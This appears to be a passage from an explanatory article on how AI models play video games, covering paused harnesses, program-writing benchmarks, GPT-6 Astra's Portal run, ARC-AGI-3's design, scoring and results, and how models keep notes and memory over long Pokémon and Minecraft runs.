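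The harness pauses the game while the model replies. It gives the model a screenshot, the game's title and genre, and whatever instructions the developer wrote. If the instructions don't list the controls, the model has to find them by trying keys, with help from a general list of likely ones. The model can press, combine and hold keys, move the mouse, click and scroll. It can't drag, so the team left out games whose instructions mention dragging.

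A second AI model watches a recording of each run and rates it from 0 (no progress) to 4 (game completed). A rating of 2 requires only reaching a new area or raising the score, but Qwen3-Omni, the best model without a history of earlier turns, reached it in just 19.5% of the itch.io games and 37.0% of the PyWeek games. The AI's ratings came within one level of a human's 90.4% of the time, while two humans came within one level of each other 93.0% of the time. The ratings are still rough, because one level is a large error when most averages are below 1.

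All 14 models in the test are open, and most have 12 billion parameters or fewer, so the scores are weak evidence about frontier models. The test is still useful for finding problems other than delay, because the game waits for the model. In a game called *Goob*, Gemma 3 recognised that the instructions said to move with the arrow keys, but it kept pressing "d" although nothing happened. A model that ignores this kind of evidence won't learn unfamiliar controls, even with unlimited time to respond.

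Varghese and colleagues also checked whether the models were doing badly because they acted only about once every three seconds. They repeated the PyWeek games with three actions a second, about nine times the original rate, and the average rating rose only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.93. The results by genre also suggest that slow action explains little of the poor performance. With the clock stopped, puzzle and adventure games had the lowest average ratings, and shooters and racing games did better. Part of this difference may come from the rating scale, though, because it is easier to score a point by accident in a shooter than in a puzzle.

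Nine of the 14 models did worse when they could see their last three turns than when they couldn't, even though this history should have helped them learn from their actions. Gemma 4 26B did better with it: its itch.io average rose from 0.71 to 1.02, the highest in the test.

### Writing a program that plays

A model can also avoid the delay by writing a program that plays in its place. PlayScriptBench, the November 2026 benchmark in which Tong and Zhang test this, divides the work into four stages:

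1. The model plays the game briefly, and a summary records what it saw and what the controls did.
2. It writes code that reads the positions of objects from a frame.
3. It writes helper functions, such as one that finds the nearest obstacle.
4. It writes the program that chooses and presses the keys.

The 16 games include Tetris, Snake, Pac-Man and Flappy Bird, so most of them are well known. The 13 models are mostly smaller or cheaper versions, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. In the main test, the final program doesn't rely on the model's own screen-reading code. It receives correct positions from reference code that the researchers supply. The benchmark then combines the two skills in a joint score,

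$$\text{Joint} = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{g=1}^{16} O_g \times S_g,$$

where $O_g$ is the accuracy of the model's screen-reading code and helper functions in game $g$, and $S_g$ is how well its program plays that game with the reference code. The average joint score was 0.155, and the best, by Qwen 3.6 Plus, was 0.265. This doesn't mean that the programs completed 15.5% of the games. $S_g$ is 0 for the worst of the 13 models and 1 for the best, so a score of 1 may still be poor play. In Flappy Bird, for example, no model's program averaged more than one point, even with correct positions.

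When the programs had to use the models' own screen-reading code, the average play score fell from 0.600 to 0.052 for Qwen 3.6 Plus and from 0.255 to 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Luna. A model that looks at the screen on every turn can correct a misjudged distance on a later turn, but a finished program repeats the error on every frame unless the model included code to handle it.

Programs are attractive because they need few calls to the model. Tong and Zhang compared writing a program with asking Qwen 3.6 Plus what was on the screen every tenth of a second. Over ten runs per game, writing a program took five calls, while asking about the screen took 2,141. The program also scored higher, 0.600 against 0.357, but only because it had the reference code. With its own screen-reading code, it scored 0.052.

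The models evidently learned something from a short period of exploration at the start, even with fixed weights. When the team removed this period, the accuracy of the screen-reading code fell from 0.793 to 0.463 for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 0.609 to 0.458 for Qwen 3.6 Plus. A page of text was enough to carry what the models had learned to the next stage. The learning stops after that, because the finished program can't change its strategy during the game.

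### GPT-6 Astra in Portal

In September 2026, an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play through all of *Portal*, Valve's first-person 3D puzzle game. The player crosses each test chamber by shooting linked openings onto walls and floors and passing through them. According to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model finishes Valve's Portal on its own*, the model had no walkthrough or scripted help.

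CozyBlaze connected the model to *Portal* using the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for models to use outside software, and a modified version of SourcePauseTool, a program that can pause the game and feed it inputs. The model received screenshots and the position of the player's character, worked out what to do while the game was paused, and sent a sequence of inputs. The tool then unpaused the game and carried out the sequence. tbreak adds that GPT-6 Astra's system for managing its context helped it retain information over the long run.

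GPT-6 Astra's run through Portal took 3,336 tool calls and almost 24 hours, of which roughly two hours were play. It would have cost $571.18 at OpenAI's developer prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, although CozyBlaze's $200 subscription covered it. Each call averaged about two seconds of play, 24 seconds of waiting and 17 cents at developer prices. A minute of play would have cost about five dollars, about the same as in AtariBench, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's 200 Atari runs cost an estimated $522 for 100 minutes of game time.

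This is a large advance on 2025, when no model reached the first checkpoint of *Doom II* even with pauses. To finish *Portal*, a model has to understand a three-dimensional room from flat pictures, plan a route through it, aim precisely and recover when a plan fails. GPT-6 Astra did all of this for the entire game, with a general set of controls and without training during the run. This is strong evidence that the best models can now choose and carry out actions well enough to play a 3D game, as long as they have time to think.

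Besides making up for slow computing, the pause makes the game easier. A person playing *Portal* has to aim and time a jump while the character is moving. With a tool that stops the game after each sequence of inputs, a model can halt at a difficult moment, examine the picture for any length of time and then send inputs with exact timing, so the game tests planning rather than coordination. Without the pause, more than 1,400 frames would go by during an average wait of 24 seconds at 60 frames a second, so the run is not evidence that GPT-6 Astra could play *Portal* at normal speed.

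The position data matters too, because players in a first-person game can't see their own character and have to judge from the walls and floor how far they have moved. The harness gave GPT-6 Astra this information directly, so the run wasn't vision-only, and nobody has reported how the model would have done with screenshots alone. A single run also doesn't show how reliably the model can finish the game, and because *Portal* is famous, this one doesn't show whether the model could do the same in an unfamiliar game. Tom's Hardware reports that CozyBlaze told readers not to treat the run as a benchmark and said that many problems remained.

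## Working out the rules of an unknown game

*Portal* introduces its ideas one chamber at a time, and GPT-6 Astra had probably read about all of them. In a game with unknown rules, the player has to use its own experiments to build a world model, which is a working account of what is in the game, how it behaves and what each action will do.

### What the player has to find out

*ARC-AGI-3* divides this work into four abilities: exploring, modelling the game, setting a goal and planning. One of the benchmark's games, which has no public name except the code cd82, shows how they fit together. The screen shows a paint container and a small pattern in the top-left corner, and no text explains either. A good player would do roughly this:

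1. Press each key and watch what changes. ACTION3 turns the container, and ACTION5 applies the paint.
2. Propose a rule that covers more than those two presses, such as that the paint lands on whichever side the container faces.
3. Use the rule to make a prediction. Turn the container, decide where the paint should land, and press ACTION5. If it lands somewhere else, the rule is wrong.
4. Guess what counts as winning. The pattern in the corner may be a picture to copy, but it could also be a map or a decoration.
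5. Plan the key presses that would reproduce the pattern, and return to an earlier step if something unexpected happens.

A player has to experiment with the game as well as look carefully at the screen. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes a program that measures the shapes and positions in a single frame and then guesses what each object is for. On 23 games not used to develop the program, it measured every position correctly, but its guesses about the objects' purposes were right only 6% to 50% of the time. Banwait therefore attaches a test to each guess, which is the action that would confirm or refute it with the least effort.

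Banwait also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a harder level of a game called ls20. With screenshots alone, the model used up its actions on objects that did nothing. With a written briefing on what the objects were and how they worked, it cleared the level in six actions. Banwait concludes that the model's problem was perception. But the briefing also explained the rules, so the result is equally consistent with a model that saw the objects and could plan, but couldn't discover what the objects were for.

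### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 isolates this kind of discovery with 135 turn-based games that a team of designers made by hand. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The standard instructions tell the model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and that it should reply with an action, and the model also gets a list of the available actions. The games have four-character codes instead of descriptive names, which might give away the goal.

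Each frame is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing moves between actions, although an action can set off a short animation.

The designers drew only on what psychologists call core knowledge: that objects persist, that shapes can be symmetrical or enclosed, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". This makes it harder for a model to work out the rules from its training data.

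Each game has at least six levels, and the first is a tutorial. A player who presses buttons at random wins the first level of ls20 about once in 355 tries, while the designers' limit for levels in general was one random win in 10,000. Later levels are harder because they add rules and combine them with earlier ones. In level 1 of ar25, for example, objects move as mirror images of each other, and in level 2 the player can move the mirror line. A player who won level 1 by accident is badly prepared for level 2.

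The games come in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games, which have 183 levels according to *Schema* (2026), a paper on discovering rules by writing programs. The ARC Prize Foundation uses another 55 semi-private games for its official scores, but these pass through AI companies' servers during testing, with a small risk of leaks. The remaining 55 are fully private and reserved for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. To show how little a public score proves, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

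About 500 members of the public tested the games in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 people and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants. Each person had one attempt at a game, with a soft limit of 20 minutes, and was paid a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished it.

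That is what the foundation means when it says that humans score 100%, not that a typical person finishes every game. In the foundation's data for the public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten players finished r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public set.

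### How the score works

The score takes the action efficiency on each level, squares it, and adds limits and weights. Let $h_l$ be the number of actions in the human baseline for level $l$, and $a_l$ the number the model used. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the model's score for that level is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

if it completed the level and zero if it didn't. The baseline is roughly the median among the people who completed the level.

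A game with $n$ levels, of which the model completed the first $k$, then gets the score

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right).$$

Level 4 therefore counts four times as much as level 1. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Suppose a game has six levels, the human baseline for level 4 is 30 actions, and a model takes 40. Its efficiency is $30/40 = 0.75$, so it scores $0.75^2 \approx 0.56$ for the level. The weights of the six levels add up to 21, so level 4 contributes $4 \times 0.56 / 21$, or about 10.7 percentage points, to the game score. It would have contributed 19 points at the human pace. If the model then gets stuck on level 5, the first term of the formula limits the game score to $10/21$, or 47.6%, however quickly the model played the first four levels.

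The paper's text limits a level's score to 115%, but its printed formula squares the limit of 1.15, which allows about 132%. Banwait's version applies the limit after squaring. The discrepancy affects only levels on which the model beats the baseline, and it can't raise a game's score above 100%.

The formula also helps to interpret very low scores. In a six-level game, a model that clears only the first level scores 4.8% if it matches the human pace. Official runs stop when the model has used five times the human number of actions on a level, and a model that clears only level 1, just within that limit, scores about 0.2%. A model that averages below 1% has therefore hardly got past the tutorials.

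### From 0.26% to 100% in eight months

The foundation announced at launch that frontier AI scored 0.26%. The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok 4.20 at 0.10%. The foundation relaxed the scoring between the launch and the revision, which may explain part of the difference. It had originally used the second-best human as the baseline, but found that one lucky run could set the standard for a level.

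Scores rose quickly from July. Most of the figures below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of official scores that omits which harness was used, so the last column draws on other reports. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness passes on the notes the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long histories.

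| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier models at launch | 0.26% | Standard |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% | Provider Adapter |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
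| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.95% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.78%, which is misleading because the harnesses were different. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still an eightfold rise in under two months. The November scores probably come from the Provider Adapter or something like it, since they are far above anything the foundation had reported for the Standard harness in September.

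Even the July scores may not be strictly comparable. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation may have tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. Opus 5 was also at a disadvantage, because there was time to test it only at the High reasoning setting, not at Max (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). It still completed five public games that no model had beaten before.

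Not all recent models can do this. Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% in September. The October scores were 5.81% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 2.82% for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.42% for Meta's Muse Spark Open and 0.17% for Inception's Mercury 3 Preview. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.55% in November. Most of these are small, fast or open models. Size or price seems to matter a lot even within a family. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44%, about 26 times as much as Haiku 5.5. Some of the gaps may come from the harness, which the list doesn't give for these models either.

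A model can be good at inferring a rule from examples someone else chose and still be poor at finding a rule through play. Inkling 2 Small, for example, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's previous benchmark, in which the model sees a few examples of a pattern and applies it to a new case. The model doesn't have to choose experiments or find out what the goal is. GPT-5.6 Sol showed a similar gap, with 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

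### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

Before scores rose, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined what went wrong in 160 replays by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The foundation's staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

The most common failure was noticing what an action did without turning it into a general rule. In cd82, the paint game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth action that ACTION3 turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen ACTION5 apply paint. It never combined these facts into a plan to turn the container towards the right side and then paint, and it scored zero. In cn04, it found a correct way to rotate a shape and then place it, but it kept trying to make whole shapes overlap and mistook changes in the top row of the screen for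 progress.

The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as Breakout, and it looked for falling sand in cd82. Other runs drew on Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. When a game looked like a familiar one, the model assumed it worked the same way and wasted actions testing the other game's mechanics. Prior knowledge therefore hurt the models here, although it helps them a lot in Pokémon.

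Sometimes a model won a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of ka59 in 37 actions. It wrongly believed that a click teleported its character, but the level was forgiving enough that acting on this belief still worked. The next level required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus 4.7 planned to click on every target, based on the same mistaken belief, and never recovered. It scored 2.04% for the game.

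Opus 4.7 settled on a theory quickly and acted on it even when it was false. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, sometimes including the right one, but had trouble committing to any of them. In ar25, GPT-5.5 described the mirror effect correctly, then moved on to theories based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. In the foundation's description, Opus 4.7 compressed its observations into the wrong rule, while GPT-5.5 often failed to compress them into any rule.

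The evidence about GPT-5.5 is weaker because its reasoning wasn't available in the official runs. The foundation instead analysed separate runs in which it asked the model to explain itself. Some of GPT-5.5's indecision may have come from the harness. When OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, it found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. Without its earlier reasoning, a model may return to an idea it has already rejected, such as that the game is Tetris. Forgetting is a less convincing explanation for Opus 4.7's mistake in ka59, because the false belief persisted from one level to the next.

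### Rules and plans in shorthand

Later models were much better at reducing a game to a few rules. Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, which the foundation's researchers had not seen a model do before, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. If a mirror line stands at column $c$, for example, the reflection of an object at column $x$ is at

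$$x' = 2c - x.$$

A model that has worked this out doesn't need to remember what happened at each position. It can also change $c$ to predict what will happen after the mirror moves.

GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for its notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives examples from two games. In s5i5, the player uses controls to rotate coloured mechanisms and change their length. The numbers 8, 9, 10 and 14 in the notes stand for colours. In wa30, the player walks around and carries things.

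| Astra's note | Game | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| `L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…` | s5i5 | The level, how far a part has rotated, and the length of each mechanism |
| `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` | s5i5 | Which cell to select for each operation |
| `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` | s5i5 | A plan, as a sequence of changes in length |
| `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` | wa30 | The turn, and the player's position, load and direction |

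A frame contains 4,096 cells, most of which don't matter for the next move. Astra's notes include only the few facts that do. They also keep the state of the game separate from the controls and the plan, so the model can work out a whole sequence of moves in writing before it acts. In another set-up, which let Astra run code, it also wrote its own solver programs.

Astra's notes look like the world model that Opus 4.7 failed to build in cd82, but the foundation chose the examples, and other models wrote similar notes. Astra's shorthand may have helped it succeed, or may just be a sign that it had already understood the game. Nobody has reported what happens if Astra has to write its notes in ordinary sentences.

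### Fewer actions than people

In runs with the Provider Adapter at the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that frontier models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, because it thought a model might solve a game but would need much more exploration to do so.

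This is the strongest evidence so far that a model with fixed weights can learn unfamiliar rules. A player that explored blindly would need far more actions than a person, even if it eventually won. Astra needed few actions, which means it learned a great deal from each one, although training on similar games may have given it some of its skill.

The human baseline includes only people who completed the level, which makes it harder to beat. But the testers earned money for finishing a game, not for using few moves. Pressing a key to see what happens takes a person almost no effort, so trying things out is often quicker than thinking. Astra could think without a time limit before each action, and the score doesn't count that thinking.

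Astra uses experience more efficiently than people do, but it costs more per game. Its runs at the highest thinking setting cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 semi-private games. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

ARC-AGI-3 can no longer separate the best models. A model that finishes a game in half as many actions as people scores no higher than one that matches them on every level, so GPT-6.2's 100% doesn't show whether it learns faster than Astra.

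### Numbers in place of pictures

The official runs test only part of what playing from screenshots requires, because the model does not have to locate objects in an image. According to OpenAI, the games return "a text representation of each frame", in which a number stands for the colour of each cell. This fits the foundation's aim of testing reasoning more than perception.

Text has an advantage over a screenshot because it gives the model the exact colour and position of every cell. But two cells that touch vertically on the screen are 64 numbers apart in the text, so the model has to reconstruct shapes that the human testers, who saw a coloured grid, could see at a glance. The foundation's statement that people and AI received identical information is true of the content, but they received it in different forms.

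Banwait tried to measure how much the input format matters, using Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of ls20. The model used 200 to 300 actions without reaching the goal when it was given the grid as numbers, but needed 12 to 24 when given a picture of the same grid. It needed 12 when Banwait added a description of the layout, and six when it could also write code to search for a route. The human baseline is about ten actions. The difference is large, but it comes from one trial on one easy level.

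*ARC-AGI-3* argues instead that the text format doesn't hold models back. It cites Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0% on a version of the game tr87 in the official set-up and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, even though the frames were still text. But that harness let the model run Python on its records of past frames, and code can easily find shapes in a grid of numbers. The result shows that the text contains enough information, but it doesn't show that a model can read it well unaided. Astra's scores are better evidence that the strongest models can now cope with text frames.

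It's unclear whether Astra would do as well from screenshots. A picture of a clean grid might make these games easier, as it seems to have done for Gemini, but a detailed screen from a commercial game would bring back the problems with locating objects that Ashok and colleagues found in Game Boy games.

### Small games with fixed rules

The rules of ARC-AGI-3 games are also easier to discover than those of most video games because the games are deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a single careful test can settle a question. If a switch opened a door only half of the time, a player who tried it once and saw nothing happen might reject a correct rule. The chance of seeing nothing in four tries would still be one in 16. A player of such a game has to repeat experiments and keep count of the results, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test.

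The games are also turn-based, so slow replies do no harm, and every level has a definite solution. The model can see which level it is on, so it gets a clear signal each time it succeeds. The set of controls is small, and people can finish most of the games in a few minutes. In a long role-playing game, by contrast, a player may take thousands of turns without learning whether an early decision was a mistake. The foundation acknowledges these limits and doesn't regard Astra's score as proof of artificial general intelligence.

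There is less evidence about unfamiliar commercial games. OpenAI cites a video by the researcher Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol wins a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model can't have memorised a guide to that challenge. But the game is a sequel to a well-documented one, and its cards have their effects printed on them, so the model could read many of the rules that an ARC-AGI-3 player would have to discover.

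## Keeping progress over thousands of turns

People can finish most ARC-AGI-3 games in a few minutes, but a long role-playing game can take a language model tens of thousands of turns. The early turns leave the context window long before the end, so the model has to write down whatever it will need later. Otherwise, even a model that reads the screen well and understands the rules may fail to finish because it keeps searching the same rooms.

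### Why a long game doesn't fit

If a Claude model plays Pokémon Red with the screen at double size, each screenshot takes 132 tokens. With a 200-token reply, every turn adds 332 tokens to the history. A turn of a desktop game at 1280 by 720 pixels adds about four times as many.

| | Game Boy screen, doubled | 1280 by 720 screen |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per screenshot | 132 | 1,196 |
| Tokens per turn, with a 200-token reply | 332 | 1,396 |
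| Turns until the history reaches 150,000 tokens | about 450 | about 107 |
| History after 10,000 turns | 3.3 million | 14 million |
| History after 230,000 turns | 76 million | 321 million |

The 150,000-token row uses the default length at which Opus 4.6 starts to shorten its history, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. The last row uses the length of a real run, in which Claude Opus 4.5 had played about 230,000 turns of Pokémon Red when it was stuck in Victory Road.

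A larger context window would help, but using all of it would be expensive. As Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains, Claude doesn't retain earlier turns between requests, so the harness has to send the history again every time. If the harness never shortened the history, the model would process about

$$\frac{332\,n^2}{2}$$

tokens over $n$ turns, which is 16.6 billion for 10,000 turns. Hu's harness never keeps more than 20 turns, and holds about ten on average. Over the same 10,000 turns it would send about 35 million tokens of history, plus the notes and instructions. Anthropic charges only a tenth of the normal price for text that it has recently processed and stored, but that discount doesn't come close to closing the gap.

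### What a harness can keep

With compaction, the model writes a summary and the harness deletes the turns it covers. The model has to choose what to keep before it knows what it will need. Suppose it passes a locked door on turn 300 and finds the key on turn 5,000. It has to keep the door in 235 consecutive summaries if compaction happens every 20 turns, but in only about ten if it happens every 450 turns.

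Models differ widely in how well they do this. On BrowseComp, a web-search test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however large a compaction budget Anthropic gave it, which suggests that its summaries were leaving out what it needed. Opus 4.5 reached 68% with the same set-up, and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The newer models are probably better at searching too, so the scores don't measure memory alone.

Notes stay outside this process. In Hu's harness, they are a single text that the model sees on every turn, so it never has to look them up. But it has to rewrite the whole text to change one line. With a folder of files, the model can edit one file and leave the others alone. A folder can also hold much more because the model opens files selectively, but a file doesn't help unless the model opens it. On a related search test, a memory folder raised Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 60.4% to 67.2%.

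Written notes preserve only what the model noticed at the time. A stored screenshot lets it look again for something it ignored, which is how Opus 4.7 worked out that it had already passed the Pokémon Center. But each screenshot uses tokens whenever the model looks at it, so the model has to choose which ones to keep.

A harness can also keep the model's private reasoning from earlier turns. A list of button presses shows that the model walked into a wall three times, but not that it was testing for a hidden door. Retained reasoning was part of the set-up that greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Keeping the reasoning also makes the history grow faster, so a long game still needs compaction or very short notes. ARC Prize found Astra tracking the state of a game in shorthand, which takes up little space.

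### Losing a detail while copying

Two runs with the model Kimi K3 show that one missing line can do a lot of damage. Hu ran them a day apart, each for up to 2,000 turns. One used the original instructions for keeping notes, and the other used the blank page that replaced them.

In the earlier run, the model delivered a parcel to Professor Oak, an errand near the start of the game, and wrote "Parcel DELIVERED" in its notes. Sixteen minutes later it rewrote the notes, left that line out and put the errand back on its to-do list. Compaction then removed the delivery from the history, so nothing in the model's context contradicted the list. The model walked back to the first town and spent about 470 turns, nearly a quarter of the run, on an errand it had already finished.

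The model rewrote its notes 160 times in that run. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of preserving a given fact, the fact survives all 160 only about 20% of the time ($0.99^{160} \approx 0.20$). In practice, a model preserves some facts more reliably than others, but frequent rewriting still gives it more chances to make a mistake.

The new instructions included a warning that the model would forget anything it left out of its notes. The model rewrote its notes only 69 times. If a fact had a 99% chance of surviving each rewrite, it would have about a 50% chance of surviving all of them. The model recorded the parcel, delivered it and went on to the next goal. Later it went back to the first town by mistake, labelled it a dead end and did not return. Hu thinks the new instructions explain most of the difference, but warns that the comparison is between two single runs with different starting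 Pokémon and random battles. The longer notes also raised the cost from $16.60 to $22.85.

### Trusting a false note over the screen

Better copying also preserves mistakes. In the later run, Kimi K3 misidentified some cone-shaped trees by the road as "climbable steps". It recorded this as "hard-won" knowledge that it shouldn't explore again blindly, and nothing that later appeared on the screen led it to correct the error.

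A false note can last a long time because it stops the model from doing the experiment that would disprove it. The small model that wrote "All movement directions fail" had little reason to keep trying them. Even if the model tries again, a single failed press seems to confirm the note. Compaction makes this worse because it deletes the original turns, so the model can't check whether it tested the claim ten times or guessed it from one blurry screenshot.

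One remedy is to record how certain each claim is. Kimi K3 started doing this without being told to. It marked parts of its map as verified, labelled a doubtful idea "UNVERIFIED LEAD", and added a reminder to trust the screen over what it remembered from walkthroughs. At one point it wrote that it was stuck and needed "to re-verify the map from scratch". These labels are useful but can be wrong. The model's false note about the trees had one of the strongest labels in the notebook.

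### Deleting a note, or not seeing its use

Notes need some tidying, or they become too long to read. Anthropic uses a process called "dreaming" to help Claude organize its memory and correct mistakes in it. But tidying can remove notes the model will need later, because a note that hasn't been useful for a while looks much like one that never will be. Opus 4.6 reportedly lost its description of the Victory Road switches this way, and then had to recognise them again from their appearance, which it was bad at.

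A model can also keep a fact but fail to apply it. Opus 4.7's notes and saved screenshots showed that one switch was to the left, yet the model took nearly a day to draw the simple conclusion that it should keep pushing the boulder left. Better storage wouldn't have helped, since the model already had the information.

The connection is harder to make when the two places are far apart. In the Safari Zone, a large park full of wild Pokémon, the player can pick up a set of gold teeth. The park's warden exchanges them for Strength, a boulder-pushing move that the player needs much later in Victory Road. Opus 4.5 knew about the exchange and had mentioned Strength earlier in the run, but it walked past the teeth and left the park without them.

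### Opus 4.5 in Silph Co., the Safari Zone and the mansion

The rest of that run shows what notes can and can't do. Opus 4.5 spent just over 50,000 turns in the Silph Co. office building, about 8,000 in the Safari Zone and 112,000 in the abandoned mansion on Cinnabar Island. The office building and the mansion account for about 70% of the 230,000 turns it had played by the time it was stuck in Victory Road. These figures come from people who followed the livestream.

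In Silph Co., Opus 4.5 kept overlooking the card key. A careful second search can still turn up a missed key, but the model couldn't keep track of the building's many floors, so it kept rechecking them for weeks. It finally picked up the key on what looked to viewers like a random visit.

Accurate notes about where the model had been might not have helped much. If it had searched the right floor, missed the key and written "nothing here", the note would have kept it away from the one floor it needed. Poor vision and poor memory therefore made each other worse in Silph Co., so we can't tell exactly how many of the 50,000 turns were due to each.

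Viewers had expected the Safari Zone to be a serious obstacle. The game ends each visit after a limited number of steps, so the player has to start again from the entrance and remember which paths lead nowhere. Opus 4.5 used its notes to search the park systematically and found Surf, the move that lets the player cross water. It mistakenly left without the gold teeth, which it needed to get Strength, another move. When it later realised this, it used its notes to get back to the teeth quickly.

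The mansion was much harder to record because its layout changes. Switches open some barriers and close others, so a note that a passage is blocked is only useful if it also records the switch setting. Opus 4.5 couldn't work out which switch affected which barrier, and it kept writing its mistakes into its notes. Because of these false entries, it searched some places again and avoided others it hadn't searched. It eventually found the key it was looking for, but viewers saw no sign that it had understood the building.

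The model succeeded by persisting where a person might well have given up. Persistence carries little penalty in a game where nothing happens until the player acts and few setbacks are permanent. The eventual success is weak evidence of learning, because a player that keeps forgetting will also find the exit if it has unlimited time.

Later models did better. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 turns. Opus 4.7 wrote good notes on the boulder puzzles there and solved them efficiently when it had to repeat them. It was also lucky, because while making room in its bag it had thrown away the item that teaches a move called Dig. Earlier Claude models had often used Dig to escape from a cave when they were confused, which undid their work on the cave's puzzles.

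### From transcript to lessons

Anthropic compares the notes of an early and a later Claude model after 14,000 turns of Pokémon. The early model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, had 31 files and was still in the second town. It wrote down what other characters told it, whether or not it mattered. Two of the files were near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. In one, the model noted that Caterpie and Weedle are both caterpillars but only Weedle is poisonous, and called this "crucial for future encounters and battles".

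Opus 4.6 had earned three gym badges and kept ten files arranged in directories. One file held lessons from its failures, including to knock out Bellsprout before it can put the player's Pokémon to sleep and to throw away unneeded items before entering a dungeon. Another entry recorded that a basement wall was solid at every position from 9 to 28, and gave the step at which the model had confirmed this.

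The entry about the wall is useful because it condenses twenty collisions into one line and shows exactly where the model doesn't need to look again. The date also makes it easier to judge whether anything has changed since. The caterpillar file is accurate, but a player could learn the same thing by meeting a Weedle.

The comparison doesn't show that better notes led to the three badges. Opus 4.6 was a stronger model in many ways, including how well it read the screen. The harness for ClaudePlaysPokemon also changed several times, including its limits on memory files, and Anthropic doesn't say that both models played under the same rules. Opus 4.6 may also have known some of its recorded lessons from its training data. For example, it noted that the bag holds 20 items in "Gen 1", the fans' name for the first Pokémon games.

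Anthropic also found that a new model can make a memory aid obsolete. In another long-running system, Sonnet 4.5 ended its work too early as it approached the limit of its context window, so the engineers made the harness clear the window. Opus 4.5 didn't stop early, so clearing the window became unnecessary.

### GPT-6 Astra's 141 hours in Minecraft

Players keep most of what they earn in Pokémon, but they can lose almost everything in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building in a world of blocks. The company Vals AI had GPT-6 Astra play Minecraft for 141 hours with ordinary computer controls. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, published on September 16, 2026, Astra got further than any other AI system had in this test and collected valuable late-game items.

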